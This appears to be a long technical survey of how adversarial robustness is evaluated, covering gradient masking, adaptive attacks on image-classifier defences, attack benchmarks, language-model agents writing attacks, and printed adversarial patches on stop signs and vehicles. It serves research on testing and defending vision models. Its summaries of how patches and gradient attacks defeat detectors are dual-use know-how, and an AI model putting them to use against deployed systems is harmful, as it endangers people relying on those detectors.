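On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other. On the network with very large scores, the cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial examples. FAB finds none on the k-winners-take-all network, where the black-box Square Attack does best. In the study's most extreme case, another network kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the ratio-loss attack.

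Croce and Hein tested 49 networks that always give the same answer for the same image. For 48 of them, AutoAttack produced a lower accuracy than the network's original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the figure from an attack that needed much more computation.

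The fixed settings also make the results comparable, because researchers testing their own defence can't choose a step size that makes it look stronger. Even small departures from these settings can matter. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB and cuts the updates from 100 to 40 for lack of computing power, and its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. That is harmless in its own comparisons, where every model is tested the same way. But the leading CIFAR-10 network is only 0.6 points ahead of its MeanSparse variant, so mixing scores from the two procedures could nearly erase a lead of that size.

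### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients when they don't point towards nearby adversarial examples. The model still fails on those images, but an attack that follows the gradients misses them. Developers often cause this by accident when they add a step that alters the image before classification.

Random resizing gives the classifier the image at a slightly different size and position each time, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Random noise causes the same problem. Compression rounds values, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero or undefined. In purification, a second network redraws the image to remove the attacker's change. This can take many steps, and the gradient may shrink to nothing or grow out of control when it is computed back through them.

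In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed remedies for these problems. For random defences, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, which averages the gradient over many draws. For compression, they ran the real defence to get the model's answer but computed the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged, which works because compression changes the image very little. They called the general technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It substitutes a smooth approximation for a step that has no usable gradient, and they also used it on purification.

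They then re-evaluated nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Four of the results were:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy reported under attack | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Best of several input transforms, including compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
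| Purification with an image-generating network | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Coarse pixel encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

The two defences without masked gradients were forms of adversarial training, and their reported results held up. The result in the last row of the table is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The developers had trained that network against a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

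Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. The first is that a one-step attack does better than a repeated one, and the second is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. Square Attack's success against the k-winners-take-all network is an example of the second. The third is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. The fourth is that raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate, and the fifth is that even an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified, which should be impossible.

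Researchers began to treat Athalye and colleagues' list of signs of masked gradients as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that it can't serve as one because some defences, particularly those that use random noise, mask gradients without showing these signs. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs might not cover every case.

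### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined 13 defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't a failure rate for defences in general, but they made the selection before knowing the results and reported every defence in it.

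The largest drop Tramèr and colleagues describe for k-winners-take-all was from 50.0% to 0.16%, on an adversarially trained network. Changing the input by less than 0.1% can switch which values this type of network keeps, so its error jumps between small plateaus, and the gradient describes only the current one. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to find the overall slope. AutoAttack, the standard attack, had left a network with the same defence at 18.50%, so its correction was large but far from complete.

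Another of the 13 defences tried to detect attacked images by adding noise and measuring how the model's scores changed. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. The detector relied on the unusually high confidence in a wrong answer that ordinary attacks produce. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image's scores match those of an ordinary photograph from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, their attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the images. The original evaluation had averaged over the noise too, but it had kept the attack objective that produced the high confidence.

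Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences using only existing techniques. They concluded that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13.

### A worked case: random transforms

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) studied defences that apply many random changes to an image before classifying it. The best known, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), uses operations such as rotation, blurring, noise and compression. Its developers had reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

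The original evaluation of BaRT used BPDA, an attack technique that had worked very well in 2018. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 16/255. BPDA reduced its accuracy from 88.10% on clean images to 52.32%. Using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced it to 25.24%. Even the crude assumption that every transform leaves the image unchanged gave a stronger attack than BPDA, reducing accuracy to 36.49%.

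One reason was that the network BPDA used as a stand-in for the transforms couldn't imitate cropping. Each pixel of its output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, and cropping can move part of a 224-pixel image much further than that.

The researchers then built the strongest defence of this type they could. They used 33 types of transform, replaced those without usable gradients, and tuned the strengths and probabilities to resist their own new attack. The defence makes $n$ copies of an image, applies a different random sequence of transforms to each, and averages the resulting class probabilities:

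$$g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(f(t(x;\theta_i))\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the random choice of transforms for copy $i$, $t$ applies them, and $\sigma$ turns the network's scores into probabilities. These are the accuracies of the same tuned defence under different attacks:

| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
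| Standard EOT attack | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

On Imagenette, the defence appears almost unaffected by AutoAttack but has almost no robustness under the new attack. Like the standard EOT attack, the new attack is adaptive and white-box, so the difference comes from the quality of the search.

The main obstacle was noise in the gradient. In a simplified setting (a smooth, convex problem, which a neural network isn't), the error left after $T$ updates shrinks roughly as

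$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\sigma_g$ measures how much the gradient varies between random draws. When the second term dominates, halving the noise does as much good as four times as many updates. Sitawarin and colleagues used this as a guide. They averaged the network's raw scores over the copies before computing the error, changed how the gradient passes back through the network, and chose an optimiser that smooths out fluctuations between updates.

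The three changes worked best together. Changing only the optimiser lowered accuracy to 23%, while making only the other two changes lowered it to 51%. The full attack still needed more than a thousand updates before its results levelled off.

AutoAttack does badly here partly because it usually stops at the first wrong answer. A randomised defence that misclassifies an image once may classify it correctly on the next draw. Sitawarin and colleagues scored each attacked image ten times with new random draws and averaged the results. Even if any single wrong answer during AutoAttack's search had counted as a failure, the Imagenette score would still have been 77.34%.

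Croce and Hein had judged AutoAttack suitable for random defences after it lowered the reported score in all nine of their tests. The Imagenette result is strong evidence against that conclusion. An attack can produce a lower score than a weak evaluation did and still leave it well above the worst case.

The better attack also reverses the ranking of defences. On Imagenette, a conventionally adversarially trained network scored 37.10% at the same budget. Compared with that network, the random defence looks almost twice as robust under the standard EOT attack but only about a sixth as robust under the new one. On CIFAR-10, the random defence keeps some robustness under the new attack, but less than the adversarially trained network's 45.30%.

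### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", had better evidence than most. It classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. It did well under AutoAttack, and unlimited attacks on it produced images that people could recognise as the target class. Researchers had seen this in robust models before, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

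*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the defence after training it with its developers' code. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy at 8/255, and ordinary PGD with 500 updates left 54.0%. The researchers then computed the attack on a version that combined the layers' predictions with a simple average, and applied the resulting images to the real defence, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. More averaging over the defence's randomness, more updates and a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%. Taking the better of this attack and a separately developed one gave 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%.

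These figures come from only 100 images per dataset, so each could be off by several points, but sampling error can't explain a 50-point drop.

A simple check would have raised doubts about the original evaluation. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then runs the attack. A good attack should find one for nearly every image, but the original attack did so for only 60%. The check is useful because the right answer is known in advance, which isn't true of the real benchmark.

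The first version of the re-evaluation also had an error. Its attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of the original photograph, so the total change could reach ten times the allowed budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues save the attacked images and check them with a separate program, a precaution any benchmark could adopt.

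A fixed attack like AutoAttack tests every model the same way, but developers can unintentionally select defences that happen to defeat it. An adaptive attack, which is tailored to each defence, reduces this risk, but the score then depends on who designed the attack and how long they spent on it. If one defence scores 40% and another 30%, the second may be just as robust but have faced a more determined attacker.

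The problem is much smaller for ordinary adversarially trained networks, where different gradient attacks give similar results. RobustBench therefore has good reason to restrict its entries and to accept lower scores found by outside attacks. Its rankings are most trustworthy for these networks. An AutoAttack score alone is poor evidence of robustness for a defence that uses randomness, purification or an unusual way of combining predictions.

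### Comparing attacks on an equal budget

New attacks are also hard to compare, because their developers test them with different models, settings and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary updates, because computing an answer and computing a gradient each counted as a pass.

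They didn't judge the attacks at a single perturbation budget. For each attack, they plotted robust accuracy against the budget and measured the area $A$ under the curve. They also built a best-case curve, with area $A^*$, from the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. An attack's score is

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A^*},$$

where $\rho$ is the clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best-case curve reaches zero. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and $\epsilon_0$ is 10, so that $\rho\,\epsilon_0$ is 9. If the best-case area is 3 and an attack's area is 4.5, its optimality is 4.5/6, or 75%.

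No attack averaged 100% across the models. For L∞ changes on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD came closest, with 97.6%. These results support AutoAttack's choice of components and its use of several attacks.

The differences between versions of the same attack are more worrying. On CIFAR-10, with changes to an image measured by their sum across all pixels, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a popular software library, scored about 26%. The ART version restarted from five random points instead of one, which used up its passes. On ImageNet with L∞ changes, another library's version scored 97% and the original code 39.1%, largely because their default measures of error differed. Stating only that a defence was tested with Auto-PGD therefore leaves out information that could change the result.

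AttackBench measures optimality relative to the attacks it includes, so even a score of 100% wouldn't prove that an attack had found the true minimum. Its limit on computation is fair for comparing attacks but unsuitable for judging defences. Athalye and colleagues argue that a benchmark shouldn't artificially restrict an attacker's computing power, since a defence that only makes attacks slower hasn't become more robust. For example, an attack on the random-transform defence that averages over ten randomly transformed copies at each of a thousand updates needs about ten times AttackBench's limit.

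### AI agents as testers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and one solution is to have AI agents write them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models do this. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

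The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research projects and 24 cleaner ones from a course on evaluating robustness. Performance on the course defences was a poor guide to performance on the research ones. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the research ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

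In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues traced where one agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck. It got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

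Many of the failures were therefore software problems and don't show that the defences are robust. The successes also need careful interpretation, because the researchers sometimes used simplified versions of defences or suboptimal settings. The percentages date from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so current agents would probably do better.

Even the 2025 results weaken the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A benchmark could run the same agent on every defence with the same amount of computation and let it write a different attack for each. The attacks might vary in strength between runs, so the benchmark would need to run the agent several times on each defence and keep the strongest attack found for each image.

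## Photographing printed patches

When an attacker alters an image file, the model receives the file exactly as the attacker saved it. With a printed patch, the printer, the lighting at the scene and the camera each change the pattern before it reaches the model.

### What changes between the file and the photograph

Printers can't reproduce every colour an optimiser can choose. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this for patches meant for vehicles seen from above. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the colours were 46% less vivid on average. According to *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, patches optimised only on a computer generally stop working once printed. To correct for this, *TRAP* photographs a printed colour chart, trains a small network to predict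 how each colour will come out, and uses those predictions during optimisation.

A narrower range of colours doesn't necessarily make a patch weaker if the attacker plans for it. Shrestha and colleagues optimised some patches with evenly spaced digital colours and others with the printable colours they had measured, keeping all other settings the same. They tested both in simulation on segmentation models, which label every pixel. The printable colours raised the average attack success rate from 65.5% to 77.5% against one model but lowered it from 55.3% to 43.4% against another.

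Distance removes fine detail. The number of patch pixels that fall within one camera pixel is

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s},$$

where $R$ is the width of the patch design in pixels, $s$ is its printed width in metres, and $g$ is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. For a design 256 pixels wide, printed 2 metres across and seen at 5.6 centimetres per camera pixel, $\rho$ is about 7. The camera averages each group of seven by seven design pixels into one colour, and the whole patch is only about 36 pixels wide in the photograph.

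A patch also looks narrower when viewed at an angle. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the attack success rate against one segmentation model was 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead and zero beyond 60 degrees. Near overhead, the rate fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. It varied less with the time of day, from 10.8% to 17.4%.

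A photograph includes all these effects without anyone having to model them, so it is the most direct evidence of what a printed patch does. However, photographs are slow to obtain. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a hired drone photographer filmed 22 video sequences of one Jeep on a desert property, where glare, dust and trees interfered with the view. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) left some combinations of light and motion untested, partly because of the cost of staff and flight approval. Nobody can repeat such a test exactly, because the light and camera position will differ.

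### APRICOT

APRICOT is a public collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. For each of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet), Braunegg and colleagues made a circular and a square patch for each of ten object classes, such as apple, cat and suitcase. Each patch is meant to make its detector report an object of that class where there is none. They optimised the patches using expectation over transformation, with random rotations and sizes but no tilt.

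The researchers printed the patches 10 inches across on matte card. Twenty volunteers photographed them with their phones in the summer of 2019. Each volunteer received three randomly chosen patches and had to photograph them in at least five public places, at various distances and angles. The photographs are much more varied than those from a laboratory test, but nobody controlled the conditions or measured the camera angle, which annotators estimated afterwards.

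APRICOT has no labels for the ordinary objects in its photographs, so scoring requires inferring which detections the patch caused. A detection counts as a "fooling event" if its confidence is above 0.30 and its box overlaps the patch's box with an IoU of at least 0.10. The low overlap requirement keeps the small detections that often appear inside a patch. The scoring rule also discards any box more than twice as large as the patch's, since it might belong to another object, such as the bench under the patch. Untargeted success counts fooling events of any class, while targeted success counts only those of the class the patch was designed to imitate. The score is the share of patches with at least one fooling event.

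For the digital comparison, Braunegg and colleagues pasted each patch into 15 photographs from the COCO collection. These are the results for patches tested on the detector they were made for:

| Detector | Targeted, digital | Targeted, photographed | Untargeted, digital | Untargeted, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

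Some of the drop may come from patch size rather than from printing and photography. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones typically filled about 2%, and larger patches generally work better.

Braunegg and colleagues also report results by size, which allows a fairer comparison. Among patches that filled less than 10% of the image, targeted success on Faster R-CNN was 7% digitally and 15% in photographs. Untargeted success was 80% digitally and 41% in photographs. Reweighting the digital results to match the mix of sizes in the photographs gives about 9% targeted and 80% untargeted success. For this detector, the difference in size can explain the whole drop in targeted success but very little of the drop in untargeted success.

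The correction is rough because only 100 of the digital images had patches that small, and even those patches were larger than most of the photographed ones. For SSD and RetinaNet, targeted success with small patches was 5% or less in both settings, too low for a useful comparison. Untargeted success against these two detectors still fell by more than half.

The untargeted scores have another weakness. The detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and they might also label a plain coloured disc as a doughnut. No volunteer photographed a blank or randomly coloured card, so we can't know how much of the 43% came from the optimised pattern. Targeted success is better evidence, since a detector is unlikely to mistake a random card for a suitcase.

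Elsewhere in the study, Braunegg and colleagues trained detectors to find patches, using digital images with either adversarial patches or random noise pasted in. On the real photographs, the best detector trained on adversarial patches reached an average precision of 94.3%, and its counterpart trained on noise reached 93.6%. Synthetic training images were therefore good enough for finding printed patches, although the detectors seem to have relied mostly on bright colours and busy texture.

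### Old patches and new models

APRICOT's patches target three detectors, all from 2019 or earlier. On any newer model they are a black-box transfer attack, and they transferred poorly even among the original three. Patches made for Faster R-CNN had a 37% targeted success rate on RetinaNet when applied digitally, but only 5% in photographs. On SSD, their targeted success rate in photographs was 0%.

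APRICOT uses one fixed patch per photograph instead of searching for the patch that most harms the detector being tested, so a new detector's score is probably a loose upper bound on its robustness. A detector could resist all 60 patches and still fail on one designed to attack it. Testing for this would require printing new patches and taking new photographs.

*Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches to the APRICOT dataset and used its photographs to test a method for finding and removing patches. This is a fair test against those patches, but it doesn't include an adaptive attack, in which patches are designed to defeat the defence being tested.

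Armory, a software toolkit for robustness tests, includes a collection of simulated videos in which each frame contains a green screen and comes with lighting information. A tester can therefore insert a new patch for each model instead of using a fixed one, but the patch's realism again depends on the transform.

### Cardboard people and a screen

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses a laboratory protocol that controls most of the conditions APRICOT leaves to chance. Life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities stood in a room with fixed lighting, and a flat screen displayed the patches so that they could be changed without moving anything else. The camera stood 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. A black screen and a random-noise patch served as controls.

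The patches were meant to hide a person from YOLOv2, an older detector. The researchers built their new patches from regions of flat colour because a distant camera blurs these less than fine detail. In the digital test, the detector's average precision was 100% without a patch, 92.2% with random noise, 25.0% with an established adversarial patch, and 22.2% and 16.3% with the two new ones.

The new patches largely kept their advantage when printed, lowering the detector's confidence more than the established patch at most distances and angles. It is unknown how much effectiveness they lost between the digital and physical tests, because the researchers measured average precision in the first and confidence in the second. The effect also varied erratically with distance, which the researchers attribute to factors such as lighting and losses in the camera.

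The detector became less confident at longer distances even with a black or random control patch. Without these controls, a distant cut-out that the detector would have missed anyway could have looked like a successful attack.

In digital tests, one of the new patches reduced the average precision of seven other detectors to between 27% and 78%, but this transfer didn't carry over to physical tests. The researchers left out the physical results because they "were not good enough to be reported". That's unfortunate, since numbers for a failed attack would help anyone estimating the real risk.

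A screen also produces its own light and shows a different range of colours from a print, so the protocol tests the effects of distance, angle and the camera, but not of printing.

### Cars seen from above

Du and colleagues tried to hide cars from a detector with two kinds of printed patch. One was a sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and the other was a set of three strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how much each patch reduced the detector's confidence on the street. Its results for the printed patches are for parked cars in sunlight.

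| Test | Roof patch | Ground strips |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, random pattern | 29% | 22% |
| Digital, optimised pattern | 71% | 81% |
| Printed, grey car | 75% | 57% |
| Printed, white car | 72% | 25% |

The roof patch worked about as well in print as it had digitally, but the ground strips lost much of their effect, so someone relying only on digital tests would have chosen the wrong design.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, while small placement errors and changes of view affect the strips more. They ran new digital tests of both designs, but their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and contains the same values, so the two papers provide results from only one physical experiment.

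In the new digital tests, the strips again reduced confidence more, by 86% against 73% for the roof patch. But the roof patch lowered the detector's mAP slightly more, from 56.2% to 6.0%, while the strips lowered it to 7.5%. Whether the designs rank differently in digital and physical tests therefore depends partly on the measure.

Woo and Lee's mAP results for the roof patch don't support their conclusion that the optimised patterns, and not just covering the car, caused most of the drop in detection performance. A random pattern on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, to 20.0%, while the optimised patch lowered it by 50 points.

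In their physical tests, Du and colleagues compared video of cars with and without optimised patches, but they didn't print a random patch as a control. In the car park, a random pattern reduced confidence by 51% in the digital test. The printed, optimised patches reduced it by 25%, 49% and 79% on three cars, so two of the three did no better than the digital random pattern.

Hartnett and colleagues tested patches against four versions of Faster R-CNN and called the printed attacks "entirely ineffective". Some of their evaluation was qualitative, and they didn't explore the possible settings systematically. Their results may differ from Du's because Du's team knew more about the scene, which makes an attack much easier. Du's team optimised its patches on photographs of the same street and car park where it later tested them. Hartnett's team optimised its patches on public image collections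 that differed noticeably from the desert where it tested them, and the drone mostly flew at about 120 metres.

Shrestha and colleagues printed their patch at a reduced scale and photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without it. They chose distances that made the models look as large as real vehicles seen from the air. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the range of simulated heights, the detector found the vehicle every time despite the patch. With no successes in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

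$$1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which gives 13.3% for 21 trials. The comparable rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the physical test doesn't show that printing weakened the attack. The bound may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial would raise it to about 35%.

Their simulations did include a control, an ordinary design of the same size. They subtract its success rate from that of the optimised patch:

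$$\text{net success}=\text{ASR}_{\text{patch}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

The optimised patches succeeded on 2.9% to 6.8% of vehicles across four object detectors, while the control, an ordinary design, succeeded on 1.1% to 4.9%. For one detector, the optimised patch reached 5.3% and the control 4.9%, a difference of only 0.4 percentage points.

### Plain squares on a stop sign

A control is more convincing when the researchers print it too. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, put patches on a stop sign in front of a small robotic vehicle and included plain white and black squares as controls. They made the adversarial patches with an image generator, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear, so that the patches would look less like noise.

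The vehicle and sign stayed still while the onboard detector ran for 15 seconds. The researchers varied the distance, the patch size and the patch's position on the sign. The table shows selected changes in the detector's average stop-sign confidence, averaged over three positions. The last column gives the range for the three adversarial patches.

| Patch size and distance | Confidence without patch | White square | Black square | Adversarial patches |
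|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.22 |
| Large, 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| Large, 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| Large, 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| Large, 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

The first row is the best evidence that the pattern itself matters. At 0.30 metres, small plain squares had almost no effect, but adversarial patches of the same size reduced confidence substantially. At the same distance, a large white square produced most of the reduction that large adversarial patches did. The black square reduced confidence more than all three adversarial patches at 0.60 metres, and the white square did so at 0.90 metres.

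D'Urso and colleagues don't give digital results for the same patches, so we can't tell how much of the effect survived printing. They also report average confidence instead of how many signs the detector missed. Without a patch, confidence ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 depending on distance, so the same reduction could push a sign below the detection threshold at one distance but leave it well above the threshold at another.

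## Drawing a patch realistically onto a real photograph

Photographs of printed patches are realistic, but testing a new patch means printing it and going out with a camera again. The REAP benchmark instead draws patches digitally onto real photographs of road signs. A tester can therefore compute a new patch for each detector and try it on thousands of signs. According to Hingun and colleagues, a full run takes about five hours on one graphics processor.

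Earlier digital tests also pasted patches onto photographs, but with simpler transforms. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, rotates, shifts and scales its patches. In many other tests, the patch always faced the camera squarely, wasn't adjusted to match the light in the scene and didn't have to be on the object under attack. REAP has a separate geometric and relighting transform for every sign.

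### The photographs and their labels

The photographs come from a public collection that Neuhold, Ollmann and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Mapillary Vistas Dataset for Semantic Understanding of Street Scenes*. The collection contains 25,000 street photographs from around the world, taken in varied weather, seasons and daylight, with polygons outlining the objects. Hingun and colleagues started with 20,000 of these and prepared 14,651 signs in 8,433 photographs.

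Vistas labels every sign only as a traffic sign. A related collection distinguishes more than 300 types but marks them only with boxes, which don't show a sign's exact shape. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on the related collection, where it was about 98% accurate, and used it to label the Vistas signs. They then checked each label against the sign's shape. This catches a circular sign labelled as a triangular one, but not one circular sign mistaken for another.

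There are two versions of the benchmark. The main one, REAP, uses the 100 most common sign types, because most of the others had fewer than ten examples. REAP-S groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size, such as octagon, circle and large rectangle. (An early version of the paper had only the 11 classes and called them REAP, so older results under that name belong to REAP-S.)

REAP-S is easier than REAP because a detector can recognise an octagon from its outline even if a patch hides the word "STOP". In an extreme test, Hingun and colleagues covered the whole face of each sign. One adversarially trained detector still got about a third of the signs right in REAP-S, but only 22% in REAP, where it also had to tell apart signs of the same shape.

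The classes in REAP-S are also very uneven, with 7,971 circles, more than half of all the signs, and only 133 pentagons. If a tester averages over classes, one pentagon counts as much as 60 circles. An average over signs mostly reflects the circles, so the same detector can have two quite different scores.

### From an outline to a tilted patch

To draw a patch on a tilted sign, the software has to know where each point on the sign's flat face appears in the photograph. It works this out from the outline:

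1. It traces the edge of the sign's mask, the set of pixels that belong to the sign.
2. It takes the convex hull of that edge, which is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around it. This fills in notches left by labelling errors or by objects in front of the sign.
3. It fits an ellipse to the hull. If the fit is poor, the sign isn't circular, and the software fits a polygon instead.
4. It compares the fitted shape with the classifier's label and flags any mismatch for a person to inspect.
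5. It picks four keypoints. On a polygon, these are four corners chosen in advance. On a circular sign, they are the ends of the ellipse's longest and shortest diameters.
6. It computes the transform that moves the same four points on a flat drawing of the sign to their positions in the photograph.

The researchers then checked every sign by eye and corrected the errors.

The perspective transform in the last step sends a point $(x,y)$ on the drawing to a point $(x',y')$ in the photograph:

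$$x'=\frac{ax+by+c}{gx+hy+1},\qquad y'=\frac{dx+ey+f}{gx+hy+1}$$

It has eight unknowns. Each keypoint provides two equations, one for each coordinate, so four keypoints are exactly enough.

A triangle has only three corners, which provide six equations. For triangular signs, the software therefore uses an affine transform, in which $g$ and $h$ are zero and only six unknowns remain. An affine transform can shift, scale, rotate and slant a patch, but it keeps parallel lines parallel, so it can't make the far side look smaller than the near side.

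Circular signs also get an affine transform, even though they have four keypoints. The ends of an ellipse's two diameters form a rhombus, and the matching points on the flat circle form a square. The only perspective transform that maps the corners of a square to those of a rhombus has $g=h=0$, so it is affine. Circles and triangles make up nearly two thirds of REAP-S, so most of its patches are drawn without true perspective.

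This makes little difference at ordinary distances. Suppose a sign is 75 centimetres wide, 15 metres from the camera and turned by 45 degrees. Its far edge looks about 3.5% shorter than its near edge, a difference of less than two pixels if the sign is 50 pixels tall.

### A patch measured in inches

An attacker's printed sticker has a fixed size, so REAP-S states patch sizes in inches. A 10-by-10-inch patch covers about 23% of the smallest rectangular sign in the benchmark and 6% of the largest. A rule that every patch must cover 10% of its sign would hide this difference.

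Converting inches to pixels requires knowing the sign's real size, which can't be calculated from the photographs because the distance and camera specifications are unknown. Hingun and colleagues assume that every sign in a class has the standard size US guidelines give for expressways, which is 36 inches for stop signs.

Real stop signs vary in size. The researchers used the size table in the US Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs*, which gives 30 inches for conventional roads and 36 for expressways. It also allows 24 inches on some low-speed roads and 48 where a sign needs more emphasis. A later edition, *Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2009), raises the minimum to 30. The table below shows how much of each sign a real 10-inch patch would cover, and how its area compares with that of the patch REAP-S draws.

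| Real width of stop sign | Share of sign covered by a 10-inch patch | Area relative to the patch REAP-S draws |
|---|---|---|
| 24 inches | 21% | 2.25 times |
| 30 inches | 13% | 1.44 times |
| 36 inches | 9% | the same |
| 48 inches | 5% | 0.56 times |

On a 30-inch sign, REAP-S in effect tests a patch 8.3 inches wide. If most of the stop signs in the photographs are 30 inches wide, the benchmark makes detectors look more robust to a 10-inch patch than they are. Hingun and colleagues acknowledge that sizes vary within a class and between countries, but they consider the approximation more realistic than covering a fixed share of every sign.

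### Matching the light

A patch at full brightness looks wrong on a sign in the shade. REAP corrects this by applying one formula to every pixel value in the patch, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{patch}'=\alpha\cdot\text{patch}+\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ adjusts the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. Values in a clean drawing of a sign run from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), but the same sign in a photograph usually covers a narrower range. The formula squeezes the patch into roughly that range.

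The software pools the sign's red, green and blue values. It sets $\beta$ to their 20th percentile, the value that a fifth of them fall below, and $\alpha$ to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. Using percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum stops a few noisy pixels from setting the range.

In an invented example, a sign's pixel values have a 20th percentile of 0.15 and an 80th percentile of 0.55, so $\beta=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.55-0.15=0.40$. A black patch pixel changes from 0 to 0.15, a white one from 1 to 0.55, and a mid-grey one from 0.5 to 0.35. The difference between black and white falls from 1 to 0.40, so a full-contrast patch keeps 40% of its contrast.

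All three colour channels use the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because separate values could change the patch's hue completely. So the formula can't reproduce coloured light, such as the orange of a low sun.

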